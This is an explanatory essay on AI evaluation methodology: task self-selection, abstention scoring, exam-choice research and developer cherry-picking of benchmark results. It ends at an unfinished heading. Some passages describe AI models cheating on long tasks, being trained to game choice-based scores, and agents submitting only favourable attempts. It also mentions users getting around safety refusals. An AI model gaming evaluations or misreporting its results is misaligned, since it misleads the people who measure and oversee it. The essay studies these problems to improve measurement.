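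The horizon can depend heavily on that decision, as the invented suite of 15-minute and four-hour tasks shows. A model passes 90% of the short tasks. Of every eight attempts at the long ones, it completes four honestly, fails two and cheats on two. Counting the cheated attempts as successes gives a pass rate of 75% on the long tasks and a 50% horizon of 64 hours. Leaving them out gives 67% and about 14 hours, and counting them as failures gives 50% and 4 hours. Counting cheated attempts as failures measures what the model accomplished as instructed, while leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on those attempts as on the others. Counting them as successes is hard to defend as a measure of skill at the task, although the exploit may itself have required considerable skill.

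By May 2026, METR's suite had become too easy for the best models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's most recent list of models without a published horizon includes several prominent ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

METR revised the method in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and concluded that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially,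 but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

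## When the test-taker chooses its own challenges

Averages, weights and fitted curves are easiest to interpret when evaluators decide which tasks each model attempts. But test-takers can often choose for themselves: a student picks one essay topic out of three, a team in a hacking contest decides which challenges to open, and an AI model may decline to answer a question. This *self-selection* makes pass rates hard to compare.

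Suppose two models each solve 80% of the tasks they chose. Under the Rasch model, a model passes 80% of tasks whose difficulty is 1.39 points below its ability. A model of ability 0 that picks tasks of difficulty −1.39 therefore scores 80%, and so does a model of ability 3 that picks tasks of difficulty 1.61. If both had taken tasks of difficulty 0, they would have scored 50% and 95%. Evaluators who know the difficulties can correct for the difference in difficulty, but they still don't know how either model would have done on the tasks it skipped.

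### What the attempted tasks can prove

Let $c$ be the share of the suite that a model attempts, $s$ the share of those tasks that it solves, and $u$ the share of the skipped tasks that it would have solved. Its pass rate on the full suite would be

$$F = cs + (1-c)\,u.$$

Nobody observes $u$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$cs \;\le\; F \;\le\; cs + (1-c).$$

A model that attempts 40% of the tasks and solves 80% of those could have a success rate on the full suite anywhere from 32% to 92%. The range is 60 percentage points wide because the model skipped 60% of the tasks, and rerunning the tasks it attempted doesn't narrow it.

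In the running example, model A could attempt only the 60 easy tasks and report a pass rate of 95%. The bounds on its full-suite pass rate would then be 57% and 97%, and the actual rate is 72%.

The bounds also show when self-chosen results can settle a ranking. If two models each attempt a share $c$ of the suite, the one with the higher pass rate is certain to be better on the full suite only if

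$$s_1 - s_2 > \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If two models each attempt 90% of the tasks, a lead of just over 11 percentage points in accuracy on attempted tasks is enough to guarantee that the leader would also score higher on the full set, but no lead is large enough if each attempts half the tasks or fewer.

The range is narrower if we assume that the model would do no better on the skipped tasks than on the attempted ones. Then $u \le s$, and the upper limit in the first example falls from 92% to 80%. This assumption is reasonable if the test-taker chooses tasks to get a high score and can tell which ones it will pass. School and university exams provide some evidence on how well people can predict which questions they will get right.

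### Exams that offer a choice

Exams have let candidates choose questions since at least 1858, when an Oxford examination included far more questions than anyone had to answer. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) quotes the official report, which praised the arrangement for leaving candidates little cause for complaint.

Fairness is harder to achieve than the report suggests. If candidates answer different questions, examiners have to adjust for differences in difficulty, which testers call *equating*. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, point out that this requires knowing how well people would have answered the questions they didn't choose, which an ordinary exam never records. Examiners can assume that people who skipped a question would have done as well on it as equally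 able people who chose it, but the exam results can't show whether this is true.

Researchers can test the assumption by asking people which questions they would choose and then having them answer all of them. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes an experiment in which Wang, Wainer and Thissen did this with 225 students. In one pair of chemistry questions, number 12 was much harder than number 11, and only 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on number 11, so most of them would have scored higher by choosing it. The students who preferred number 11 did better on both questions than those who preferred number 12.

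In this pair, the weaker students tended to choose the harder question. An examiner who saw only the chosen answers would have compared stronger students on the easy question with weaker students on the hard one, so the raw scores would have exaggerated the difference in difficulty.

On other tests, weaker test-takers may choose the easier questions. Patterson cites Fitzpatrick and Yen's study of Maryland's school tests, in which pupils in grades 3 and 5 who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores. The pattern was less clear in grade 8. An examiner can't apply a standard correction for choice, because even the direction of the correction may differ from one test to another.

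Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem Choice by Test Takers*, studied a state examination in Oregon that let students answer either of two long problems. One problem was more popular, and scores differed depending on which one students chose. If, for example, students who chose one problem averaged 60% and those who chose the other averaged 50%, the first problem may have been easier, or abler students may have preferred it. These explanations call for different adjustments. Linn and colleagues concluded that the scores would need some form of equating before anyone used them for important decisions.

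Essay topics give a better idea of how well people judge their own chances. In *Choice Among Essay Topics* (Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, 1996), history students said which of two topics they preferred and then wrote on both. Scores averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, consistent with the assumption that people do no worse on what they choose. But 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history scored higher on the other topic. Some of them may have chosen sensibly and been unlucky with the marking, since essay marks vary between readers.

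Thissen and colleagues conclude that a test can offer choice and remain fair only when the choice is unnecessary. Nobody gains by choosing among questions that are equally hard for everyone, and if the questions differ in difficulty, equating removes the advantage of picking an easier one. Wainer and Thissen (1994) are slightly less strict in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*. They accept that a test can include choice if its makers do extra work, including collecting answers from fully motivated people who did not select their own questions. They rule out equating for portfolios, where each person submits their own selection of work, because there can be as many versions of the test as there are people. Evaluators would face the same problem with an AI agent that picks its own research projects.

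### When choice improves a test

A test with fixed questions can also be unfair. A student who is good at historical analysis may never have been taught the period in the question. The score then partly reflects the teacher's syllabus, and letting students choose the period can reduce that influence.

The essay study provides evidence for this. Bridgeman and colleagues correlated essay scores with a separate measure of students' knowledge of history. In US history, the correlation was 0.40 for the preferred topic and 0.34 for the other. In European history, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.44. The preferred essay was therefore a modestly better guide to proficiency in both subjects.

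Powers and Bennett (1998), in *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, randomly gave students one of four versions of an experimental test of generating hypotheses. Two versions let students choose questions. Students did better on a question when they had chosen it than when they had to answer it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations according to Patterson's summary. There was also some sign that scores on different questions agreed more closely when students could choose. But Patterson also cites a study of persuasive writing in Georgia in which students who chose between two topics did no better than those assigned a topic.

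Whether choice helps depends on what the score is for. An exam in constructing an argument can let people choose the topic, because the topic is incidental. Patterson's counterexample is a medical licence, for which candidates should not be able to choose between applying sutures and drawing blood, because a doctor has to do both. The same distinction applies to AI models. If a firm will let a model hand difficult jobs to a person, it can estimate what it will get from the share of jobs the model accepts and the model's pass rate on them. That pass rate is misleading if the firm needs the model to take every job.

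### Why adaptive tests can be fair

In an adaptive test, people also answer different questions, but an algorithm chooses them, giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. A weak and a strong test-taker may both get about half their questions right, so it is more meaningful to compare their estimated abilities than their percentages.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when the usual estimates remain valid. Let $R$ record which questions a person answered, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ the results on those questions, and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ the results the person would have had on the rest. With ability $\theta$ and difficulties $b$, the condition is

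$$\Pr(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, \theta, b) = \Pr(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}).$$

Once we know the observed answers, we learn nothing more from which questions were selected, either about the person's ability or about how they would have done on the other questions. An adaptive algorithm meets this condition because it selects each question using only the earlier answers and the known features of the questions.

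Hofmann and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind to test language models. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. These values were fixed before a new model took the test, so the method could correct for differences in the questions each model received.

The correction still depends on the formula fitting the model. Suppose the easy and hard tasks in the running example have Rasch difficulties of −2 and 2. Model B's 85% on the easy tasks implies an ability of about −0.3, and its 40% on the hard tasks implies about 1.6. An adaptive test could give B quite different scores depending on which tasks the algorithm chose.

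### How private knowledge breaks the correction

A test-taker that chooses for itself may know something about its chances that the difficulty values don't capture. Suppose that every task in a suite has difficulty 0 and that a model has ability 0, so it would pass half of them. The tasks come in two equally common types that the model can tell apart, and it passes 80% of one type and 20% of the other. If it attempts only the type it is good at, the formula gives its ability as

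$$0 + \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

The estimate is far too high even though the difficulty values are correct on average. If the algorithm had no information about the two types, it would give the model both, the model would pass about 50%, and the estimate would be correct.

Pena and colleagues describe a simulation by Bradlow and Thomas in which people's choices broke the condition. In it, 5,000 people answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one question from each of 75 pairs. When people could tell which questions they were likely to get right, the standard Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the paired ones. When the choice depended on ability instead, the model overestimated the difficulty of hard questions and underestimated that of easy ones.

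The size of these errors depends on how people choose, and Bradlow and Thomas said very little was known about that. In the simulation where choice depended on ability, people of above-average ability picked the easier question 95% of the time, while the rest picked the harder one 95% of the time. Patterson doubts that weaker students would behave like this, and thinks they probably can't tell which question is easier and choose more or less arbitrarily.

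A test can offer a more limited choice by letting people pick the difficulty of their next question but not the question itself, as in *Self-Adapted Testing* (1987). The study randomly assigned participants to one of three tests drawn from the same bank of verbal questions: self-adapted, fixed easy or fixed hard. The self-adapted test gave higher ability estimates and reduced the effect of test anxiety, with no overall loss of precision. People generally moved to harder questions as they went on, and more anxious people started with easier ones.

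Test-takers who choose only a difficulty level can't look for a familiar topic, so they can make much less use of private knowledge. If the difficulties are already known, someone who chooses easy questions gets less credit for each success. The benefit in the study came largely from reducing anxiety, so it is less clear what AI evaluators would gain from such a test.

### Estimating the effect of choice

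Statisticians have tried to include the choice in the model instead of ignoring it. In *Item response models for examinee-selected items* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2012), the idea is to give each person a second number, $\gamma$, for how much they gain by choosing. As Pena and colleagues write it, the Rasch formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \gamma - b.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0.5 raises a person's chance of passing a question from 50% to 62%. If the test has only chosen questions, we can estimate only the sum $\theta+\gamma$ from the answers. Separating the two requires more information, such as answers to compulsory questions.

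Wang and colleagues found that their models recovered the right values in simulations. In data from a college entrance exam, more able people generally made better choices, which is consistent with the chemistry experiment. But Pena and colleagues note that adding $\gamma$ does not guarantee valid results when people choose based on private knowledge.

Liu and Wang's alternative approach estimates how likely people are to choose each possible combination of questions. This works for a few combinations but quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 questions from 50, and the method estimates two numbers for each. Pena and colleagues calculate that the exam would need more than 900 trillion candidates under the usual rule of at least ten people per estimated number.

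Their own solution predicts each question's difficulty from how central the question is in the network of choices, which they calculate from how often people choose each pair of questions together. In simulations where 1,000 people each chose 20 of 50 questions, this method recovered the difficulties much better than the standard Rasch model.

The method requires popularity to reflect difficulty, and the formula linking the two is based on simulations. Real people also choose questions for other reasons. Patterson cites a study of English literature exams in which candidates tended to choose questions that appeared earlier on the paper. If candidates do this regardless of difficulty, the method's difficulty estimates could reflect the order of the questions.

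### When an AI model declines to answer

A model that says it doesn't know has chosen to skip a question, which researchers call *abstention*. Suppose that one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. A more cautious model answers 60 questions, gets 54 right and declines the other 40. The scoring rule decides which of them looks better:

| Scoring rule | Model that always answers | Cautious model |
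|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 54% |
| Right answers as a share of attempted questions | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers minus a quarter of the wrong ones | 50% | 52.5% |
| Right answers minus all the wrong ones | 20% | 48% |

If each wrong answer deducts $k$ points, the cautious model scores $54-6k$ and the other scores $60-40k$. The cautious model therefore scores higher when the penalty is more than about 0.18 points. A smaller penalty may suit someone who can easily check the answers, but in medicine or law a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right answer does good.

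The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-k(1-p)$ points on average and declining earns nothing, so it should answer when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess can only help. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. On a question with four options, a penalty of one third of a point means a blind guess scores zero on average.

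For the test to be fair, evaluators have to tell the model what the penalty is. Otherwise, a model trained to answer everything will lose points under a rule it had no way of knowing about. Even with clear instructions, the score combines knowledge of the subject with the ability to judge when an answer is likely to be right, so a low score doesn't show which of these the model lacks.

*A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) separates ability from the tendency to leave questions blank. Its model, for human exams, assumes that people leave a question blank when they don't know the answer and decide not to guess. Two people with the same knowledge can therefore leave different numbers of blanks. This approach would suit AI models that differ in how cautious their training has made them, but not refusals on safety grounds, because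 an AI model may refuse a question about explosives even though it could answer it correctly.

For refusals, the bounds are more informative than any single score. If a model refuses 40% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge and answers half of the rest correctly, it would get between 30% and 70% right if it answered everything. Under Inspect's rule, detected refusals count as zero, so the model would score 30%, which describes what an ordinary user would get from it. Someone worried about users who can get around the refusals can use the 70% upper bound instead, or test a version of the model that does not refuse.

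Running out of time is different from declining a task. *Modeling Not-Reached Items in Cognitive Diagnostic Assessments* cites earlier findings that estimates of ability and difficulty are biased whether examiners ignore unanswered questions or mark them wrong. An agent that reaches its token limit with ten tasks untouched hasn't judged them too hard. Evaluators can avoid confusing unreached tasks with declined ones by recording why each task has no answer and by giving each task its own budget.

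### Contests and how models choose

A security contest encourages competitors to choose their challenges well. Suppose a contest has 20 easy challenges worth 100 points each and 5 hard ones worth 500 each. Two equally skilled agents have a day to compete. One starts with the easy challenges, solves 12 and earns 1,200 points. The other starts with the hard ones, solves 2 and earns 1,000. The 200-point difference comes from the order in which they worked, which matters in a contest but does not measure how good either agent is at finding security flaws.

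The results table also may not show whether a competitor failed a challenge or never opened it. This matters when comparing AI agents with human teams, because a team of five has to leave some challenges untouched, while a developer with enough money can run a copy of its agent on every challenge at once. Comparing only the challenges that both sides attempted doesn't solve the problem, because the people probably chose challenges that suited them.

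Evidence on how AI models choose between tasks is thin. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated it was to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they offered it two tasks and had it choose one and carry it out. When a model chose the same task both times a pair came up, that task had a rating 12 points higher on average than the alternative. (Nahum and colleagues say that the ratings don't imply any inner experience.)

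For scoring, it matters more whether models choose tasks they can do well. The ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the quality of the finished work, as judged by another language model. This is consistent with models having some private knowledge of what they do well, which may inflate their scores, but the evidence is indirect. Although the ratings also predicted which tasks models chose, this doesn't establish that models did better on those tasks than they would have on the ones they rejected.

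The models' choices also changed with the wording of the instructions. When Nahum and colleagues added a sentence saying that a task was probably too difficult and effort was pointless, the models strongly avoided it. A promised reward of $1,000 or a threat of punishment made them choose it more often. The share of tasks a model attempts may therefore depend on the instructions as well as its ability, so two laboratories using different instructions could get different results from the same model.

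### Scoring skipped tasks

The simplest remedy is to count every skipped task as a failure. The score is then $cs$, the lower bound. A model can't raise this score by avoiding hard tasks, and a declined job is a failure for a user who needs every job done. But the score rewards guessing and understates what a cautious model can do.

Evaluators who want to know a model's ability across the suite can instead assign tasks at random. Suppose they draw 40 tasks from a suite of 100 and the model solves 32. The full-suite rate is then probably between about 70% and 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model had picked the 40 tasks itself and solved 32, the range would be 32% to 92%. If the model declines a few of the randomly assigned tasks, the bounds still apply, but they will be narrow.

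Random assignment also works as a check on a model that has already chosen. Suppose it chose 40 tasks and solved 32. The evaluators draw 15 of the 60 skipped tasks at random, require the model to attempt them, and find that it solves 6. Their estimate of the full-suite rate is

$$0.4\times0.8 + 0.6\times0.4 = 56\%,$$

with a standard error of about 7 points. This version of the "choose, then answer everything" experiment is much easier with AI models than with students, because a model doesn't get tired and evaluators can start each task in a fresh session. It costs more when a single task takes many hours of computing.

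Evaluators can also score how well a model chooses tasks, separately from its ability to solve them. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks, and evaluators ask it to pick the 40 it is most likely to solve. Random picks would give a pass rate of about 60%, and perfect picks would give 100%. If the model solves 80% of its picks, its choices score halfway between random and perfect. This score would be useful to a firm that wants a model to recognise which jobs it should pass to a person.

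Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, go much further and argue that examiners can measure proficiency as reliably from a person's choice of questions alone as from marking the answers. The chemistry experiment suggests how this could work, since preferring question 12 was a sign of weakness. But such a score would be easy to manipulate. Students who learned which choices earned credit could make them without being any better at chemistry, and developers could train an AI model to do the same.

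Thissen and Wainer also recommend having people record their choices before they attempt the questions. For AI agents, this would prevent a more serious form of selection, in which an agent tries every task and submits only the attempts that are going well.

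## When developers choose what is tried and reported

Developers can select favourable results too. They can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, leave out benchmarks on which the model did badly, or announce the problems it solved without mentioning the ones it failed. Each number may be accurate, but readers who take it as typical will be misled.

### The best of several equal results

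Suppose two versions of a model are equally good and would each average 70% on a test, but luck moves each measured score up or down by 3 points, with equal probability. The better score is 67% only if both versions are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 73%. A developer who publishes the better score will therefore report, on average,

$$0.25\times 67\% + 0.75\times 73\% = 71.5\%.$$

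The gain increases with the number of versions. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $k$ scores exceeds the true value on average by

| Versions tested | Average gain | Gain if $\sigma$ = 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $\sigma$ | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 $\sigma$ | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 $\sigma$ | 3.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 $\sigma$ | 5.0 points |

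Reporting the best-scoring of several versions inflates the score less when all versions answer the same questions, because a lucky choice of questions raises all their scores together. If three quarters of the variance is shared, the inflation halves. A developer can remove it by testing the chosen version again and publishing only the new score.

Pooling runs can also raise a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Choosing the better run would not have raised the score, while counting every problem solved in either run gives eight, or 17%. A developer can legitimately report the 17% if it labels the score as pass@2.

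### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Using data from two million of these comparisons, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

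In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points. By the formula above, a gain that large requires the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would produce that spread only if each version had received about 30 votes, so the gain mostly requires real differences in how much voters like the versions. The winner then deserves much of its rating. But a rival that submits one version can't pick the best of several, and the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers get.

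Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore get much better at answering Arena voters' prompts without improving as much on other tasks.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than rival models. They accept that there are good reasons for private testing, but they want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test privately at once, for example to three.

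### Choosing the benchmarks

A developer that tests only one version of its model can still choose which results to show. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks on its own model and an equally good rival. Its model will lead on about ten by chance, and if the developer announces only those ten, its model will look better on everything.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in under half of the releases. A buyer comparing two models will often find few scores that both developers have published.

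Developers also choose how to describe a score. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding benchmark, and some called it a test of reasoning. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

These figures can't show how often developers dropped a benchmark because of a bad result. A model that generates speech needs different tests from one that writes code, and developers have good reason to drop saturated benchmarks and try new ones. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents, where a developer may report more results.

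Some evidence suggests that the scores developers do publish are accurate. For one leading model from each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the score from its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. The published score exceeded Epoch's by the most for Llama 4 Maverick, at 69.8% against 67.0%.

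The comparison would miss moderate inflation in any one model, because Epoch's standard errors are 2 to 3 points and a difference would have to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Choosing the best of ten versions would typically add less than that. Combining the models is more informative. For seven of the eight, the developers' published scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of roughly one point. Mistral had not published a score for the eighth, so Epoch used one from a third party. Typical inflation on this benchmark is therefore probably below about 3 points. But GPQA Diamond is one of the benchmarks that developers report most often, so this comparison is weak evidence about results they leave out.

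### Solved problems without a denominator

Selection is much harder to judge when a developer announces solved problems instead of a score. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's well-known conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The number of problems the model failed matters a great deal to someone who wants to try it on their own problem.

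In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten results, and put the cost of the computing needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent as much on without solving. At $2,000 per attempt, a solution costs $20,000 on average if one attempt in ten succeeds, and $200,000 if one in a hundred does.

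The bounds for skipped tasks can't be used here because they require the total number of tasks, which is unknown. Ten solved problems could be out of a total of ten or ten thousand.

The mathematician Terence Tao has repeatedly warned about selective reporting. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

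Mathematicians' estimates from early 2026 suggest that there were many failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which showed success rates of one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Tao estimated that one to two percent of the open Erdős problems were easy enough for AI to solve with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. On a list of about 650 problems, that is roughly 7 to 13. This share of problems needn't match the success rate per attempt, since people can make many attempts at the same problem and may try the easier ones first.

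### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a benchmark to supply the missing denominator, the number of problems tried. Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős problems, 652 of which were open when he made his selection. He chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and he and Epoch AI turned these into 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

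Epoch ran five models on all 68. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because the solution cost $405 at Astra's real prices, which was over the limit. OpenAI hadn't published those prices, so Epoch's software had calculated its costs at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. A limit of $500 would have made the score 3 out of 68.

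Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two every time, so its two official successes were not luck. The last two show why it matters whether a score comes from one attempt or several. Another 172 attempts, at 56 of the other conjectures, produced no solution.

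Astra solved five important open problems, with costs starting at $47, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. Reporting only the solutions and the lowest cost would mislead readers about the expense. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the five solutions but states that they are not a benchmark score, because the attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules.

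The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture about distances, the written proof was 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Success rates also depend heavily on who chooses the problems and how hard they are. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier system that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and solved nine (2.5%), some of which were only parts or variants of a problem. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but not published. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. This too is a best-of-several result, so no single system may have solved all seven. Problems with short known proofs are also likely to be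 easier than problems that have resisted experts for decades.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and did disclose how many problems it had given the model. The total was roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed more than 100 solved problems without saying which ones.

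Neither 722 out of 4,000 (18%) nor 372 out of 4,000 (9%) is a success rate, because one problem can produce several manuscripts, including alternative proofs, and some manuscripts report progress instead of a full solution. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too. But some of the proofs may be wrong. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that by late October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs.

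Outsiders also lack some of the information needed to check how the model got its results. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published average computing costs but not the prompts or the cost of each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that until others can run the model, he would treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go.

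Bloom's list provides a rough check on such releases, because he chose its 68 problems before the October release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them (25%) had been solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and with or without AI, so it is not a score for any model. Epoch lists official runs, its own other attempts and outside solutions separately.

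### What a self-chosen success proves

If a published proof is correct, the problem is solved, no matter how many others the model failed. A high score on a multiple-choice test, by contrast, can come from luck. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get ten in a row right about once in a million tries, and a developer who published only that run would have shown nothing about the model's knowledge. Random guessing would not produce a long, correct proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

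A correct proof doesn't show that the model worked without help or that its main ideas were new. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A correct proof is also weak evidence of how likely the model is to solve the next problem. To estimate that, readers need to know about its failures as well.

### Fixed lists, fixed budgets and independent runs

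The simplest remedy is to publish the list of tasks before anyone runs a model, and then report a result for every task on it. A developer can do this with a list someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten problems in an earlier First Proof set, so readers can count failures as well as successes.

Even with a fixed list of tests, a developer could run it twenty times and report only the best run, so the rules also have to set the number of attempts and the budget for each. If independent evaluators then run every model under the same rules, developers also can't withdraw a disappointing score. But independent runs cost money, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

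Publishing the list also lets developers train for it. Solutions to the open problems will enter later models' training data, so Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

### Random tests for strategic developers

Developers who know which skills a benchmark covers have a reason to neglect the others, even if no test question leaks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the tasks secret and drawing them at random.

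Suppose society cares equally about four skills, but evaluators can test only two. A developer can build a specialist model that scores 90% on those two skills and 30% on the others, or a broad model that scores 75% on all four. If the evaluators publish which two skills they test, the specialist scores higher, 90% to 75%, although its average over all four is only 60%. If they instead keep the two skills secret and test one of them at random, a developer who thinks all four are equally likely to be tested expects 60% from the specialist and 75% from the broad model. That developer will build the broad model, because it doesn't know that two of the skills can't be tested.

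Truong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the loss to society from the developer's choice is at most

$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi).$$

Here $\mu$ is how much society cares about each task, $\tilde\pi$ is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear, and $B$ is the largest difference between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when $\mu$ and $\tilde\pi$ match and 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below 1/4. In the example, if the developer learns which two skills the evaluators can test, the distance is 1/2, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

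A test with one random task would also be far too noisy for a leaderboard. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its average is about 13 points over five random tasks and about 4 points over 50. But publishing more tasks reveals more about what the evaluators test. If developers started with the right beliefs and have seen $m$ tasks from a universe of $N$, the bound on the loss becomes $4Bm/(m+N)$. With 1,000 possible tasks, the bound becomes useless within seven weeks if evaluators publish 50 tasks a week, but stays informative for over a year if they publish five. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep finding and adding the kinds of tasks they have missed.

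The proposal depends on what developers believe, which evaluators can't observe. A developer who expects next year's test to resemble this year's will train for this year's test, even if the tasks are secret. The evidence so far consists of proofs and a partly simulated experiment, so nobody knows how real developers would respond.

Random tests also make it more important to stop developers from withdrawing scores. If each submission gets its own five random tasks, with a standard error of 13 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Evaluators who draw small random tests therefore need to publish every result, as Singh and colleagues recommend for Chatbot Arena, or give all of a developer's versions the same tasks.

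## What graded scores can show about dangerous capabilities

To apply a safety threshold, evaluators need to know whether a particular model has one specific capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. They can rarely tell from the model's average score, which is used to rank models on everything in a suite.

### Ruling a capability out or in

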